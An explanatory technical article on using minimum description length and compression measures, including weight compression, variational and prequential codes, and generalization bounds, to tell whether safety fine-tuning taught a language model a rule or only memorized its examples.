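# Compression-based tests of whether a model learned a rule or memorized its training examples

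## Learning a rule, memorizing cases, and measuring both in bits

Compression-based tests of learning use the length of a description, counted in bits, to judge whether a trained model has learned a rule behind its training examples or memorized them one by one. The tests come from the minimum description length (MDL) principle, a theory of statistical inference dating from the late 1970s, which holds that the best model of some data gives the shortest total description of model and data together. A rule usually takes fewer bits to write down than all the cases it covers, so a short description is some evidence of a rule. One possible use is to check safety training, the further training of a language model on examples or preferences meant to make it behave safely, for instance by refusing harmful requests.

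Suppose a developer trains a model on 1,000 requests, 500 harmful ones to refuse and 500 harmless ones to answer, and the model then gets all 1,000 right. It may have learned a rule that separates harmful requests from harmless ones, in which case it would also refuse a harmful request that wasn't in the training set. Or it may have memorized the 1,000 answers, in which case it would respond to a new request as it would have without the safety training. Nearly everything users type will be new to the model, so a perfect score on the training requests doesn't show whether the training worked.

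The training in this example is fine-tuning, in which the developer takes a model that has already learned language from a huge body of text and adjusts its weights (the numbers that determine its output) on a much smaller set of examples. In supervised fine-tuning, each example pairs a prompt with the reply the model should give. Reinforcement learning from human feedback instead adjusts the weights using people's preferences between replies. Developers do not rely on fine-tuning alone. The International AI Safety Report's *Second Key Update* (2025) describes a strategy of "defence-in-depth", which combines safeguards in training with others at deployment and in later monitoring. But if the training safeguards work only on the trained cases, no test on those cases will reveal this limitation.

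### Rules and lookup tables

Kim and Kim (2026), in *Refuse without Refusal*, ran an experiment much like the imagined one. They fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B, a model with 8 billion weights, on 256 safety examples mixed with 1,024 ordinary instructions. The model then complied with only 2% of the harmful prompts in each of two benchmarks, so it had evidently done more than store 256 refusals. But on two sets of harmless prompts that sound dangerous, it gave a proper answer only 39% and 41% of the time. For example, when asked how to blow up a balloon, it apologized and declined.

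Kim and Kim then removed the stock apology from the training replies, leaving only the explanation of what was wrong with each request. Proper answers to harmless requests that resembled harmful ones rose to 71% and 60%. Compliance with harmful prompts stayed at 2% on one benchmark and rose from 2% to 6% on the other. Both runs used the same 256 requests, yet the two models responded differently to new ones. Kim and Kim attribute this to boilerplate refusals tying the model's behavior to surface features of the wording.

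Whether the first model learned a rule depends on which new cases count. It did for blunt harmful prompts, but hardly for prompts about balloons. *Benign interpolation and Occam's razor* (Sterkenburg, Herrmann and Romeijn, 2026) lays out the standard vocabulary for philosophers, which specifies the cases with a distribution D over inputs and their correct labels. The empirical error of a model is the share of training cases it gets wrong. Its true risk is the probability that it gets a fresh case from D wrong, and the generalization gap is the difference between the two.

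Relative to D, a rule is a compact function of the input with low true risk. A lookup table stores answers only for particular training cases, so its empirical error is zero, but on new inputs it does no better than its default. Sterkenburg and colleagues note that any number of classifiers fit any given sample perfectly and disagree elsewhere. Some of those will be compact functions other than the one the developer intended, which is a separate problem from memorization.

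A rule can also hold on only part of D. In a toy case from *Excess Description Length of Learning Generalizable Predictors* (Donoway, Joren and colleagues, 2026), a rule that saves Δ bits per case on a share π of the distribution improves the expected loss by only about π × Δ. By the same arithmetic, a refusal rule that fails on 1% of traffic, say in one rare language, looks almost perfect on average, even though someone trying to get around the refusals will look for that 1%.

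A model can apply a general rule to most inputs and memorize the answers for a few odd ones. Counting in bits handles this mixture naturally.

### From probabilities to bits

One bit records the answer to one yes/no question. Picking out one of eight equally likely outcomes takes three bits, because 2 × 2 × 2 = 8. Each of those outcomes has probability 1/8, and −log₂(1/8) = 3. The same formula works when probabilities are unequal. An efficient code uses −log₂ p bits for an outcome of probability p, so likelier outcomes get shorter codewords.

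A code cannot make every codeword short. If no codeword is the beginning of another, so that the reader always knows where one ends, then the sum of 2^(−length) over all codewords is at most 1. This is Kraft's inequality, and it makes codes and probability distributions correspond to each other. According to *Does Compression Imply Generalization?* (Yang, Shi and colleagues, 2026), a single distribution determines a code that is optimal to within one bit.

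For a model that outputs probabilities, a label's codelength therefore measures surprise. If the model gives the correct label a probability of 0.99, encoding the label takes 0.014 bits. At 0.5 it takes one bit, the same as a coin toss. At 0.01 it takes 6.6 bits, so a confident mistake produces a much longer code than an uncertain prediction.

Blier and Ollivier (2018), in *The Description Length of Deep Learning Models*, describe the setting in which these costs add up. A sender has the inputs and the labels. A receiver has the inputs, in the same order, but no labels. If both hold the same model, the sender can transmit all n labels in

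−Σ log₂ p(yᵢ | xᵢ) bits,

where xᵢ is the i-th input and yᵢ its label, with at most one extra bit for the whole sequence. This sum is also the cross-entropy loss, the quantity that standard training of classifiers and language models pushes down. The only difference is the unit: training software normally uses natural logarithms, so one divides by 0.693 to get bits. An average loss of 0.10 in a training log is 0.144 bits per label, or 144 bits for 1,000 labels. When the label is a written reply, its codelength is the sum over the tokens, the word fragments from which the model builds text.

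The code length counts the bits needed to send the labels but not the inputs, because the model has to learn how labels depend on inputs. Yang and colleagues give this as the usual convention in supervised MDL. If the inputs were counted, the text of 1,000 requests would take far more bits than the 1,000 refuse-or-answer decisions.

There is a catch, which is that the receiver does not have the trained model. Training needed the labels, and the labels are what the receiver lacks. The most direct remedy is the two-part code: send the model first, then the data encoded with its help, for a total of

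L(model) + L(data given model).

In *A Tutorial Introduction to the Minimum Description Length Principle*, Grünwald illustrates the trade-off with curves fitted to points. A polynomial of high enough degree passes through every point, so there are no errors to encode, but its coefficients take many bits. A straight line takes few bits to describe but leaves large errors, which take many bits to encode. The total number of bits is smallest for a polynomial of intermediate degree.

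For the 1,000 safety labels, the accounts look like this if the intended rule takes 50 bits to state.

| What the sender transmits | Model | Labels given the model | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| The raw labels | 0 | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| A lookup table | 1,000 | 0 | 1,000 |
| A rule with no exceptions | 50 | 0 | 50 |
| A rule that gets 20 labels wrong | 50 | about 148 | about 198 |

Sending a lookup table takes as many bits as sending the labels, because the table is just a list of them. Knowing in advance that exactly half the labels are refusals would save only about five bits. The bottom row shows the mixed case, a rule with a small table of exceptions. The sender uses 10 bits to say how many exceptions there are and 138 to say which of the 1,000 cases they are. The total, including the rule, is still a fifth of the full table's.

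The 50-bit figure is somewhat doubtful because it depends on the language used to state the rule. In ordinary text encoding, 50 bits is about six characters. "Refuse whatever would help someone do harm" fits in 50 bits only if the sender and receiver already share a language in which harm is nearly a primitive term. A pretrained language model may come close to being such a language, but an untrained network does not. Grünwald raises the same problem for two-part codes in general. The same hypothesis can be long under one code and short under another, so the procedure becomes arbitrary if the analyst can choose the code freely.

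If the sender and receiver agree on a language before either has seen a label, a short description that fits the labels is evidence that it will also be right on new requests, and a counting argument shows how strong that evidence is. Fewer than 2⁵¹ descriptions are 50 bits long or shorter. If one of them would get at least 5% of new requests wrong, its chance of getting 1,000 independently drawn requests right is at most 0.95¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 2⁻⁷⁴. Multiplying by the number of descriptions puts the chance that any such bad rule fits all 1,000 requests below 2⁻²³, or about one in eight million. A 50-bit rule that fits them all is therefore almost certain to be right on more than 95% of new ones. The argument doesn't work for tables, because there are 2¹⁰⁰⁰ of them and one will fit any set of labels.

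The argument holds only if the new requests come from the same distribution as the old ones, which is a strong assumption for safety training.

### The shortest description, and why nobody can compute it

The table above assumed that the 50-bit rule was already known. In practice, we start with the data or a trained network and have to find out how short a description could be. The theoretical answer is Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest computer program that prints the data and halts.

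Grünwald illustrates compression with three sequences of 10,000 binary digits. The first repeats 0001 over and over, and a one-line loop prints it. The second records tosses of a fair coin, and the shortest program that prints it almost certainly just contains the sequence itself. The third has about four times as many 0s as 1s and no other pattern, so it compresses partly, to roughly 7,200 bits. The choice of programming language changes these lengths by at most a constant that does not depend on the data. This constant is negligible for very long sequences, but with 1,000 labels and a 50-bit rule it could easily exceed all the other lengths being compared.

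A more serious problem is that no program can compute Kolmogorov complexity for every input. If one could, a second program could use it to search through all strings for the first one whose complexity exceeds a million bits, and print that string. The search program would be only a few thousand bits long, but by definition no program under a million bits can print that string, so this is a contradiction.

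Any program that prints the data is a description of it, so its length is an upper limit on the length of the shortest description. *The World Is Bigger!* (2025) mentions lowering this limit by brute force, running all possible programs in parallel and keeping the shortest one that has printed the target so far. But *Dialectics for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) points out that one cannot in general certify that the current best is the true minimum. Practical MDL methods instead replace general-purpose programs with narrower codes, for which a computer can find the shortest description. According to Grünwald, the drawback is that some regular data will never compress under these codes.

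Every codelength measured on a real model is therefore an upper bound on the ideal one, so a short codelength is stronger evidence of a pattern than a long one is of its absence. If an analyst compresses 1,000 labels into 50 bits, the labels have a pattern. If the analyst can only get them down to 900 bits, the labels may have no pattern, or the code may be too weak to capture it. For example, ordinary compression software can't compress the binary digits of π, even though a short program can generate as many of them as one likes.

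Labels from a random number generator are the exception. Most strings have no short description, and Blier and Ollivier prove a version of this for random labels. If n labels come independently and uniformly from K classes, then with probability at least 1 − 2^(−δ) no code of any kind can compress them below n log₂ K − δ − 1 bits. For 1,000 coin-toss labels and δ = 20, the bound is 979 bits, and the chance that any code beats it is at most about one in a million. An experimenter who trains a network on random labels therefore knows beforehand that there is no rule to learn and that the network has memorized any labels it gets right.

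### Networks that fit random labels

Zhang, Bengio and colleagues (2016) ran a well-known version of this control in *Understanding deep learning requires rethinking generalization*. They trained standard image classifiers on CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten classes, and then trained them again after replacing every label with a random one. One of the networks, a small version of Inception with 1,649,402 parameters, reached 100% accuracy on the training set and 85.75% on the test set when trained on the true labels without regularization (added measures against overfitting). With random labels, it again reached 100% on the training set but 9.78% on the test set, about what guessing among ten classes would give.

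Zhang and colleagues fitted networks to random labels without retuning anything, and training took longer only by a small constant factor. On ImageNet, which has over a million images and 1,000 classes, a larger Inception network fitted 95.20% of the random labels. Networks also fitted images whose pixels were random noise.

Training accuracy therefore cannot show whether a network learned a rule or memorized its examples. Neither can the number of parameters, which was the same in both Inception runs. Parameter counts also don't reliably rank different networks by how well they generalize. A plain network with one hidden layer and 1,209,866 parameters, fewer than Inception, also fitted the true labels perfectly but scored only 50.51% on the test set. Memorization needs few parameters. Zhang and colleagues construct a two-layer network with 2n + d weights that can reproduce any labeling of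 n points in d dimensions. If each of the 1,000 safety requests is a list of 4,096 numbers, 6,096 weights are enough, and an 8-billion-weight model has more than a million times as many.

They also randomized only some of the labels. The networks still fitted every training label, and test error rose steadily as the share of random labels grew. So at intermediate levels, a network was learning the pattern in the correct labels and memorizing the random ones, which is the mixture of rule and table in the bottom row of the accounts above.

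Morris, Sitawarin and colleagues (2025), in *How much do language models memorize?*, tried to measure the mixture in language models. They divided the information a model holds into "unintended memorization", which is about the particular dataset, and generalization, which is about the process that produced the data. When they trained models on uniformly random data, where there is nothing to generalize, memorization leveled off at about 3.6 bits per parameter. On real text, the models memorized until that capacity was full, and then unintended memorization fell as they began to generalize.

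Safety training is unlikely to work the same way, with a full memory pushing the model toward a rule, because the safety labels take up so little room. Morris and colleagues' largest models had 1.5 billion parameters, but if their figure for capacity per parameter holds at 8 billion, the model can store about 29 billion bits, and the table of safety labels needs only 1,000. If fine-tuning does find a rule, the cause must be something other than lack of room.

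Researchers still dispute what that something might be. A popular answer is that training tends to find simple networks among all those that fit the data, and that simple networks generalize. Sterkenburg and colleagues object that this answer draws its credibility from an older result about a different kind of simplicity. Classical learning theory has theorems that link generalization to the simplicity of a whole class of models, since a small class is unlikely to contain a model that fits by luck. The counting argument about 50-bit rules has that form. The newer accounts instead define simplicity as a property of the one network that training produced, such as small weights or a short description, and according to Sterkenburg and colleagues no theorem connects that property to performance on new cases. For a compression test, the objection means that the analyst has to fix the code before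 looking at the labels, because a code devised afterwards can make any network look simple.

### From Rissanen and Dawid to language models

Solomonoff, Kolmogorov and Chaitin introduced the idea of the shortest program in the 1960s, and Wallace and Boulton published a practical relative of minimum description length (MDL) in 1968. Rissanen (1978), in *Modeling by Shortest Data Description*, introduced the MDL principle itself. He observed that the number of digits needed to write down a time series depends on the model one assumes, and proposed choosing the model that minimizes that number. According to Grünwald and Roos (2019), in *Minimum Description Length Revisited*, the 1978 paper coined the name and introduced the two-part code. Dawid (1984), in *Present Position and Potential Developments*, proposed judging statistical methods by how well they forecast each observation from the ones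 before it, an approach he called "prequential", short for predictive sequential. The same year, Rissanen turned this idea into a code that encodes each label using the model as it stood before training on that label, so nobody has to send the model. Blier and Ollivier applied both the two-part and prequential codes to deep networks in 2018, and Donoway and colleagues based their 2026 account of what fine-tuning adds to a language model on the prequential code.

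## Compressing the trained weights

The two-part code suggests testing a trained network directly by compressing its weights as far as possible without changing its behavior. If the network still answers all 1,000 safety requests correctly when its weights take only 200 bits, it can't be storing 1,000 separate answers.

Training software commonly stores each weight as a 32-bit number, so a network with a million weights takes 32 million bits. Blier and Ollivier note that this is about 200 times the number of bits needed to send the labels of CIFAR-10's 50,000 training images. By that count, almost any network looks worse than a lookup table, but most of those bits have nothing to do with the labels. DeMoss, Sapora and colleagues explain in *The Complexity Dynamics of Grokking* (2024) that trained weights still contain random information from their starting values and from the training process,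 and that this noise makes up most of the compressed size unless the analyst removes it first.

### Pruning, rounding and random subspaces

Pruning sets the least useful weights to zero, so the sender transmits only the positions and values of the rest. If pruning removes 90% of a million weights, listing which 100,000 remain takes about 469,000 bits, and their values take another 3.2 million at 32 bits each. Quantization then rounds each remaining weight to one of a few permitted values. With 16 permitted values, each weight takes log₂ 16 = 4 bits, so the whole network takes about 869,000 bits. That is still about five times as many bits as the CIFAR-10 labels take. The published compression methods that Blier and Ollivier checked also used far more bits than the raw labels.

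Qiu, Finzi and colleagues (2026) object in *Requential Coding* that codes of this kind grow with the number of weights, even when the network has learned little. A network with billions of weights trained on a handful of examples must have a short description, because anyone with the random seed and the examples could retrain it, but its weights will usually be neither sparse nor easy to round.

A third method avoids the problem by restricting training itself. The network starts from weights θ₀, and training can move it only within a random low-dimensional subspace:

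θ = θ₀ + Pz,

where P is a fixed random matrix and z is a short list of coordinates. A pseudorandom generator produces both θ₀ and P from a seed, so the sender transmits the seed and z. A thousand coordinates at 32 bits each take 32,000 bits, whether the network has a million weights or a billion. The drawback is that the analyst has to train the network this way from the beginning. The short code then describes the restricted network, which may differ from the one the developer wanted to test.

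### Counting only what fine-tuning changed

In fine-tuning, the sender and receiver can both start with the pretrained model. The description length is then the number of bits needed to encode the weight change given the original weights, plus the number needed to encode the labels using the changed model. Encoding the change is enough because the receiver can use it to rebuild the fine-tuned model, as Zhu, Alur and Kang (2026) explain in *Non-vacuous Generalization Bounds for Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*.

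The compressed size of the whole model would not show whether safety training taught it a rule or made it memorize answers. At 4 bits per weight, a model with 8 billion weights takes 32 billion bits, nearly all of which encode what it learned before safety training. A 1,000-bit table of safety answers would add one part in 32 million.

The usual way to keep the change small is LoRA (low-rank adaptation). It freezes a weight matrix W₀ with d rows and k columns and learns two thin matrices, B with r columns and A with r rows. The layer then uses

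W₀ + (α/r)BA,

where α is a fixed scale and the rank r is small. For a matrix of 4,096 by 4,096 and r = 1, training adjusts 8,192 numbers instead of 16.8 million. But low rank is not the same as a short code. At 16 bits each, those 8,192 numbers take 131,072 bits, enough room for the table of safety answers 131 times over. So even rank-1 safety training could in principle be memorization.

Some fine-tuning tasks need only a handful of numbers, and a variant called TinyLoRA takes advantage of this. It computes the leading directions of W₀, generates several random matrices from a seed, and learns only how much of each random matrix to mix in. The receiver already has W₀ and the seed, so the sender transmits only the mixing amounts. Zhu and colleagues used lists of 16 amounts, each rounded to one of five values, so one list takes about 37 bits.

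### The variational code

Quantization on a single grid gives every weight the same precision, although the labels may determine one weight tightly and another hardly at all. The variational code sets the precision separately. Before seeing any labels, the sender and receiver agree on a prior α, a probability distribution over weights. Training then produces a second distribution β, the posterior, which is narrow for weights that matter and wide for weights that don't. The codelength is

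KL(β ‖ α) + E[−Σ log₂ p_θ(yᵢ | xᵢ)],

where the expectation is over weights θ drawn from β. The second term is the expected cost of the labels. The first, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, is the average of log₂(β(θ)/α(θ)) over the same draws, and it measures how far the labels have moved the weights from the prior.

Suppose a weight has a normal prior with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. If its posterior has mean 0.5 and standard deviation 0.01, the weight takes about 6.1 bits to encode. If the posterior standard deviation is 0.5 instead, it takes about 0.6 bits. A weight that the labels do not constrain keeps its prior distribution and takes no bits.

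It may seem odd that the sender can transmit a weight without paying for all its digits. Hinton and van Camp explained this in 1993 with what became known as the bits-back argument. It works as follows:

1. The sender has to draw specific weights θ from β, which takes random bits. Instead of tossing coins, the sender uses about −log₂ β(θ) bits of some other message that the receiver also wants.
2. The sender transmits θ using the prior, at a cost of −log₂ α(θ) bits, and then the labels using θ.
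3. The receiver decodes θ and the labels, and now has the full training data. The receiver repeats the training, obtains β, and works out which bits of the other message must have led to θ.

The receiver gets those bits without extra transmission, so the sender can subtract them from the message length. The net length is log₂(β(θ)/α(θ)), which averages to the KL term.

Blier and Ollivier tested this code on the random-label problem by training a small network on MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits, to minimize the variational codelength. With the true labels, the total codelength fell below the length of the raw labels, and the weights accounted for half of the total. With random labels, the total settled at the length of the raw labels, and the weights carried no information. Ordinary training of the same network does memorize random labels, but under the variational code memorizing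 doesn't shorten the total, because the bits saved on the labels are needed to encode the weights.

The method works less well on harder data. On CIFAR-10, the best variational network produced a code 54% as long as the raw encoding and classified fewer than 70% of test images correctly, compared with more than 90% for ordinary training. Blier and Ollivier obtained much shorter codes with the prequential method, which never sends the weights.

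### Searching for the shortest code

A variational code also depends on its prior, and a poor prior can make a simple network look complicated. In *Bridging Kolmogorov Complexity and Deep Learning*, Shaw, Cohan and colleagues (2025) looked for codes without this weakness for Transformers, the type of network behind current language models. They proved that there are description-length objectives whose minimum, as the Transformer's resources grow, comes within a constant number of bits of the best two-part code of any kind. They proved this by constructing a Transformer that runs a program stored in extra tokens placed before the input, so a pattern with a short program can also be encoded in weights that take few bits to describe.

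Shaw and colleagues then built a version that ordinary training software can optimize. It is a variational code whose prior has several peaks, so weights take few bits to encode if they cluster around a few values. They tested it on parity, the task of deciding whether a string of 0s and 1s contains an odd number of 1s. Every model got all the training strings right.

| Starting weights | Training objective | Bits for the weights | Bits for the training labels | Accuracy outside the training distribution |
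|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | Ordinary loss | not given | 25 | 56.4% |
| Random | Description length | 2,800,000 | 240 | 60.4% |
| Set by hand | Description length | 870 | 0 | 100% |

The objective ranked the solutions correctly. The hand-built weights had by far the shortest description and were the only ones that worked reliably on longer strings. But from a random start, the optimizer ended up with a description more than 3,000 times as long. In a simpler test on a two-layer network, Shaw and colleagues traced a similar failure partly to the prior, whose peaks had merged into one during training.

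As with other codelengths, a short code for the weights proves that the network is simple, but failing to find one does not prove that it is complex. Here the code could express the pattern, but the search failed. An analyst with only the 2.8-million-bit result could not have guessed that 870 bits were enough for parity.

### The local learning coefficient

Singular learning theory, a branch of statistics that Sumio Watanabe developed, offers a way to estimate how far weights could be compressed without first finding a code that compresses them. In classical MDL theory, describing the d parameters of a model trained on n examples takes about (d/2) log₂ n bits, because n examples determine each parameter to within roughly 1/√n, and writing a number to that precision takes (1/2) log₂ n bits. This assumes that different parameter values give different predictions, but in neural networks, many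 changes to the weights leave the predictions unchanged.

Urdshals, Lau and colleagues (2025), in *Compressibility Measures Complexity*, therefore replace the parameter count with a volume. Take all the weight settings near the trained one whose loss is at most ε higher, and let V(ε) be the volume they fill. As ε shrinks, V(ε) shrinks approximately in proportion to ε^λ. The exponent λ is the local learning coefficient. Since a region that fills a fraction V of the space takes −log₂ V bits to specify, a large region is cheap to describe. With n examples, the best tolerance is about 1/n, and the cost of the model comes to

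λ log n − (m − 1) log log n + a bounded term,

where m is a whole number that also depends on the shape of the region.

In a model with two weights, λ = 1 if the loss rises in every direction like a bowl, and making the tolerance 16 times stricter requires 4 more bits. If one of the weights has no effect, the low-loss region is a long valley with λ = 1/2, and the same change requires 2 more bits. At more complicated crossing points, λ can be 1/4, and the change requires 1 more bit. For a bowl in d dimensions, λ = d/2, so the classical formula is a special case.

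To test the theory, Urdshals and colleagues used training checkpoints of the Pythia language models, which range from 14 million to 6.9 billion weights. For each checkpoint, they found the coarsest quantization that raised the loss by no more than 0.5. They estimated λ separately, by randomly perturbing the trained weights and measuring the average rise in loss. The coarsest tolerable quantization and the estimated λ were linearly related, with R² of 0.98 or higher over the checkpoints included in the fits.

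The match is close, but the fits leave out some checkpoints, and both quantities tend to rise during training, which could account for part of the correlation. Results for other forms of compression were less regular. The estimates also look wrong in absolute terms. They are in the hundreds for models with up to billions of weights, and Urdshals and colleagues list these "unrealistic values" among the method's open problems. They add that their framework does not yet explain what fine-tuning contributes. The experiment also did not separate rules from memorized text, since a model that learns more of either may need more precise weights.

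### Weight complexity during grokking

Grokking, in which a small network first memorizes its training examples and only much later begins to get new ones right, is a better setting for telling rules from memorization. DeMoss and colleagues studied it on arithmetic modulo 113, which has 12,769 possible equations for each operation. They trained small Transformers on 20% or 30% of these equations. At intervals during training, they simplified each weight matrix, rounded the result, and searched for the combination of simplification and rounding that compressed best while keeping the loss within a fixed tolerance.

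The compressed size rose while the networks memorized and fell when they generalized. Networks trained without regularization never generalized, and their compressed size stayed high. This is the expected pattern if compression can detect a rule.

However, detecting the pattern required a good compressor. When DeMoss and colleagues ran bzip2, a standard file-compression program, on the raw weights, the compressed size barely changed throughout training. Rounding alone produced codes about twice as long as the full method's and missed the rise and fall in some networks that did generalize. An analyst using either of these weaker methods could have concluded that a network that had learned a rule was still memorizing.

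*Grokking as Compression* (2023) reports that the linear mapping number, which reflects how many distinct linear functions a network combines, also fell between memorization and generalization. On one task it briefly rose again afterwards.

DeMoss and colleagues suggest that simplification is the central mechanism behind generalization. Mehendale and Chopra (2026), in *Subspace Crystallization in Grokking*, tested this by comparing when the two occur in a one-layer Transformer learning addition modulo 97. They tracked effective rank, a measure of how many directions a weight matrix uses. Every network memorized its training data within 250 steps, but test accuracy took between 6,500 and 21,000 steps to reach 95%. Effective rank fell fastest about 900 steps after test accuracy reached 95%, whether the network generalized early or late. In networks that generalized, the rank of one key matrix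 fell by about 60%, compared with 15–23% in networks that only memorized.

Mehendale and Chopra also forced some matrices to have low rank from the start. This should have helped if compression caused generalization, but it left the time to generalize unchanged or made it longer, and limiting the rank of the input embedding stopped 15 of 20 runs from generalizing at all. This is good evidence that low rank does not cause generalization, at least in this task. It also means that an analyst who measured rank too early would find a network that had already learned the rule but whose weights had not yet fallen in rank.

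The simplification hardly happened in a second architecture, a network with one hidden layer. The network reached 100% test accuracy, but preserving its outputs to within 10% took between 122 and 127 of the 128 directions in its first layer. Networks trained on random labels needed 123, so by this measure a network with a perfect rule was no more compressible than one that had memorized noise. When Mehendale and Chopra trained the same architecture with a different loss function, the number fell to between 70 and 81. Compressibility therefore depended on the training method as well as on whether the network had found the rule.

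The result also depended on which behavior the compressed network had to preserve. The first network could lose about half its directions at one stage without becoming less accurate, because its correct answers had come to score well above the alternatives. Removing the directions changed the outputs, but not enough to change which answer ranked first. An analyst who measures only accuracy could therefore mistake a more confident network for a simpler one.

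### Guarantees from short codes

A short code for the weights can also give a guarantee about new cases. In a standard bound, which Qiu and colleagues use, the error on new cases is with probability 1 − δ at most

training error + √((L ln 2 + ln(1/δ)) / 2n),

where L is the codelength of the model in bits and n is the number of independent training examples. This extends the counting argument about 50-bit rules to models that make some training errors. With 1,000 safety labels and 95% confidence, a 50-bit weight change adds at most about 14 percentage points to the error rate. A 1,000-bit change adds 59, and since guessing on balanced labels is wrong only half the time, the guarantee is then worthless.

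For large models, the difficulty is making L small enough. According to *Compute-Optimal LLMs Provably Generalize Better With Scale* (2025), earlier bounds that treated each document as one example required compressing the model by a factor of more than 100, which severely degraded it. The paper instead based its bounds on 4-bit quantization, and these were the best available until Qiu and colleagues introduced a different code in 2026.

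One way to compress a trained model is to encode a training process that the receiver can repeat. A student model generates candidate training texts, and a teacher model, trained on real data, picks the ones the student will learn from. The sender transmits only the picks. A receiver with the same random seed generates the same candidates and repeats the student's training. When teacher and student nearly agree, each pick takes very few bits to send. The total code length is approximately the sum over training steps of the KL divergence between them.

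For models trained on 20 tokens per weight, the usual ratio for making the best use of compute, the code took about 1 bit per weight. For billion-weight models, this gave better bounds than an idealized 4-bit quantization that loses no accuracy. At equal loss, larger models also had shorter codes. When Qiu and colleagues trained on the same 100 million tokens repeatedly, the codelength term grew faster than the training loss fell, and the best bound came after roughly one pass. That fits with memorized data building up gradually, which an analyst looking only at the final weights could easily miss.

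Zhu and colleagues obtained the first useful bounds of this kind for language models fine-tuned by reinforcement learning on tasks where a program can check the answer. They trained a teacher with ordinary LoRA, trained a TinyLoRA student to imitate it, and then rounded the student's few adjustable numbers. The base model was Qwen3.5-4B, with about 4 billion weights, and the tasks were mathematics, programming, general knowledge and database queries. The students kept 84–97% of the teachers' performance, and their weight changes were on average 14,796 times more compressible than the teachers'. The guaranteed accuracy was within 6–11% of the student's measured accuracy and exceeded the base model's accuracy by 9–51%.

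These guarantees relied on large training sets, from about 439,000 to 2.5 million prompts. On the three smaller sets, the codelength lowered the guaranteed accuracy by 7 or 8 percentage points, which by the formula implies weight changes of roughly 6,000 to 9,000 bits. With only 1,000 safety labels, the formula would give no guarantee for a change of that size.

These guarantees hold for the compressed model, and *Non-vacuous Generalization Bounds for Deep Neural Networks without any modification* (2025) warns that they may not hold for the original. A developer who compresses a safety-trained model to certify it should therefore deploy the compressed version or show separately that the two models behave alike.

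The guarantees also assume that new requests come from the same distribution as the training prompts. The cases that matter most in safety training break this assumption. For a shifted test set, such as requests in a new language, Zhu and colleagues derive a separate bound by testing the model directly on labeled examples of the new kind. With 1,000 labeled examples and many sampled replies to each, the margin is about four percentage points, regardless of the codelength of the weight change.

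### Why compression can remove rare behavior first

Behavior that disappears when the weights are compressed was not necessarily memorized. Urdshals and colleagues point out that lossy compression is always relative to a particular loss on a particular dataset, and that the choice of loss and dataset determines which capabilities are preserved.

Suppose a model refuses harmful requests in a rare language, and tokens from these refusals make up one in 100,000 of the text used to measure the loss. If compression destroys the refusals and raises the loss on each of those tokens by 10, the average loss rises by only 0.0001. That is 5,000 times smaller than the tolerance of 0.5 in the Pythia experiments, so preserving the refusals would barely help a compressor stay within that tolerance, even if they followed a general rule for that language. A memorized answer to a very common request could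 survive compression, because losing it would raise the average loss more.

This argument is based on how the tolerance works, not on an experiment with safety training. An analyst can reduce the problem by setting a separate tolerance for each kind of request, including the rare ones. But to find out whether the lost refusals followed a rule, the analyst would have to test the uncompressed model on new harmful requests in that language.

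## Coding each label before the model trains on it

A long code for the weights may just mean that the compressor failed to find a shorter one. The prequential code avoids this problem by not encoding the weights. It encodes each label using the model from before it trained on that label, so every label counts as a new case. If a model only memorizes its training labels, they don't help it encode later labels more briefly unless the same input appears again.

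### The algorithm

The sender and receiver start with identical models and the same inputs, but only the sender has the labels.

1. The sender encodes the next block of labels with the current model, at −log₂ p bits per label.
2. The receiver decodes the block with an identical copy of the model.
3. Both train their copies on all the labels sent so far, following the same procedure.
4. They go on to the next block until no labels are left. The codelength is the total number of bits sent in step 1.

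If each block holds a single label, the formula is

L = −Σ log₂ p(yᵢ | xᵢ, θᵢ₋₁),

where θᵢ₋₁ stands for the weights after training on the first i − 1 examples. The predictions multiply together into one probability for the whole sequence of labels, so by Kraft's inequality a code of this length exists, to within one bit.

Retraining after every label is rarely practical, so Blier and Ollivier divide the data into larger blocks:

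L = t₁ log₂ K − Σₛ Σᵢ log₂ p(yᵢ | xᵢ, θₛ₋₁).

The first t₁ labels form block 1, which takes log₂ K bits per label for K classes because no trained model exists yet. In fine-tuning, the pretrained model can encode this block instead. The outer sum runs over the blocks from the second onward, and the inner sum runs over the labels in block s. The weights θₛ₋₁ come from training on all the blocks before block s. Donoway and colleagues note that the order of labels within a block doesn't matter, since the same weights encode all of them.

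The sender never transmits the model's weights, but the receiver ends up with the same trained model. Both start with the same weights. As long as their weights match, the receiver can decode the next block of labels. Both then train on the same data, so their weights still match afterwards. Yang and colleagues list what the two must share beforehand: the network architecture, the initial weights, the optimizer with its settings, and the inputs. Training also uses random numbers, so Blier and Ollivier add a shared random seed. After the last block, the receiver can make as many further passes over the data as the sender did, without receiving any more bits.

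In practice, nobody sends anything. The analyst runs the training and adds up the losses.

### A rule learner and a lookup learner

The following numbers are invented. Two models train on the 1,000 balanced safety requests, and both learn to answer all of them correctly. One gradually learns a rule, while the other memorizes each answer and stays at chance accuracy on requests it has not seen.

| Labels | Rule learner, bits per label | Rule learner, bits | Lookup learner, bits |
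|---|---|---|---|
| 1–50 | 1 | 50 | 50 |
| 51–100 | 0.6 | 30 | 50 |
| 101–200 | 0.3 | 30 | 100 |
| 201–400 | 0.1 | 20 | 200 |
| 401–1,000 | 0.02 | 12 | 600 |
| Total | | 142 | 1,000 |

The 142-bit total is almost certainly not due to luck, because random labels almost never compress by more than a few bits. It is still higher than the 50 bits a two-part code would need for the same rule, because the model has to learn the rule from examples. More than a third of the bits come from the first 50 labels, when the model has learned almost nothing about the rule.

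The lookup learner's total is 1,000 bits only if it gives each of the two possible answers 50% probability when a request is new. If it instead gave one answer 90% probability and was right half the time, each label would take 1.74 bits on average, for a total of about 1,740. A prequential codelength greater than the uncompressed length of the labels is therefore a sign of overconfidence.

### Blier and Ollivier's measurements

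The experiment that brought this code to modern deep networks compared several ways of sending the 60,000 training labels of MNIST and the 50,000 of CIFAR-10. The uniform code gives each of the ten classes the same probability. The random-subspace entries in the table include the weights but not the labels, so the true totals are higher.

| Code | MNIST, kbit | MNIST test accuracy | CIFAR-10, kbit | CIFAR-10 test accuracy |
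|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uniform | 199 | 10% | 166 | 10% |
| Random subspace, weights only | 9.28 | 90% | 92.8 | 70% |
| Variational | 22.2 | 98.2% | 89.0 | 66.5% |
| Prequential | 4.10 | 99.5% | 45.3 | 93.3% |

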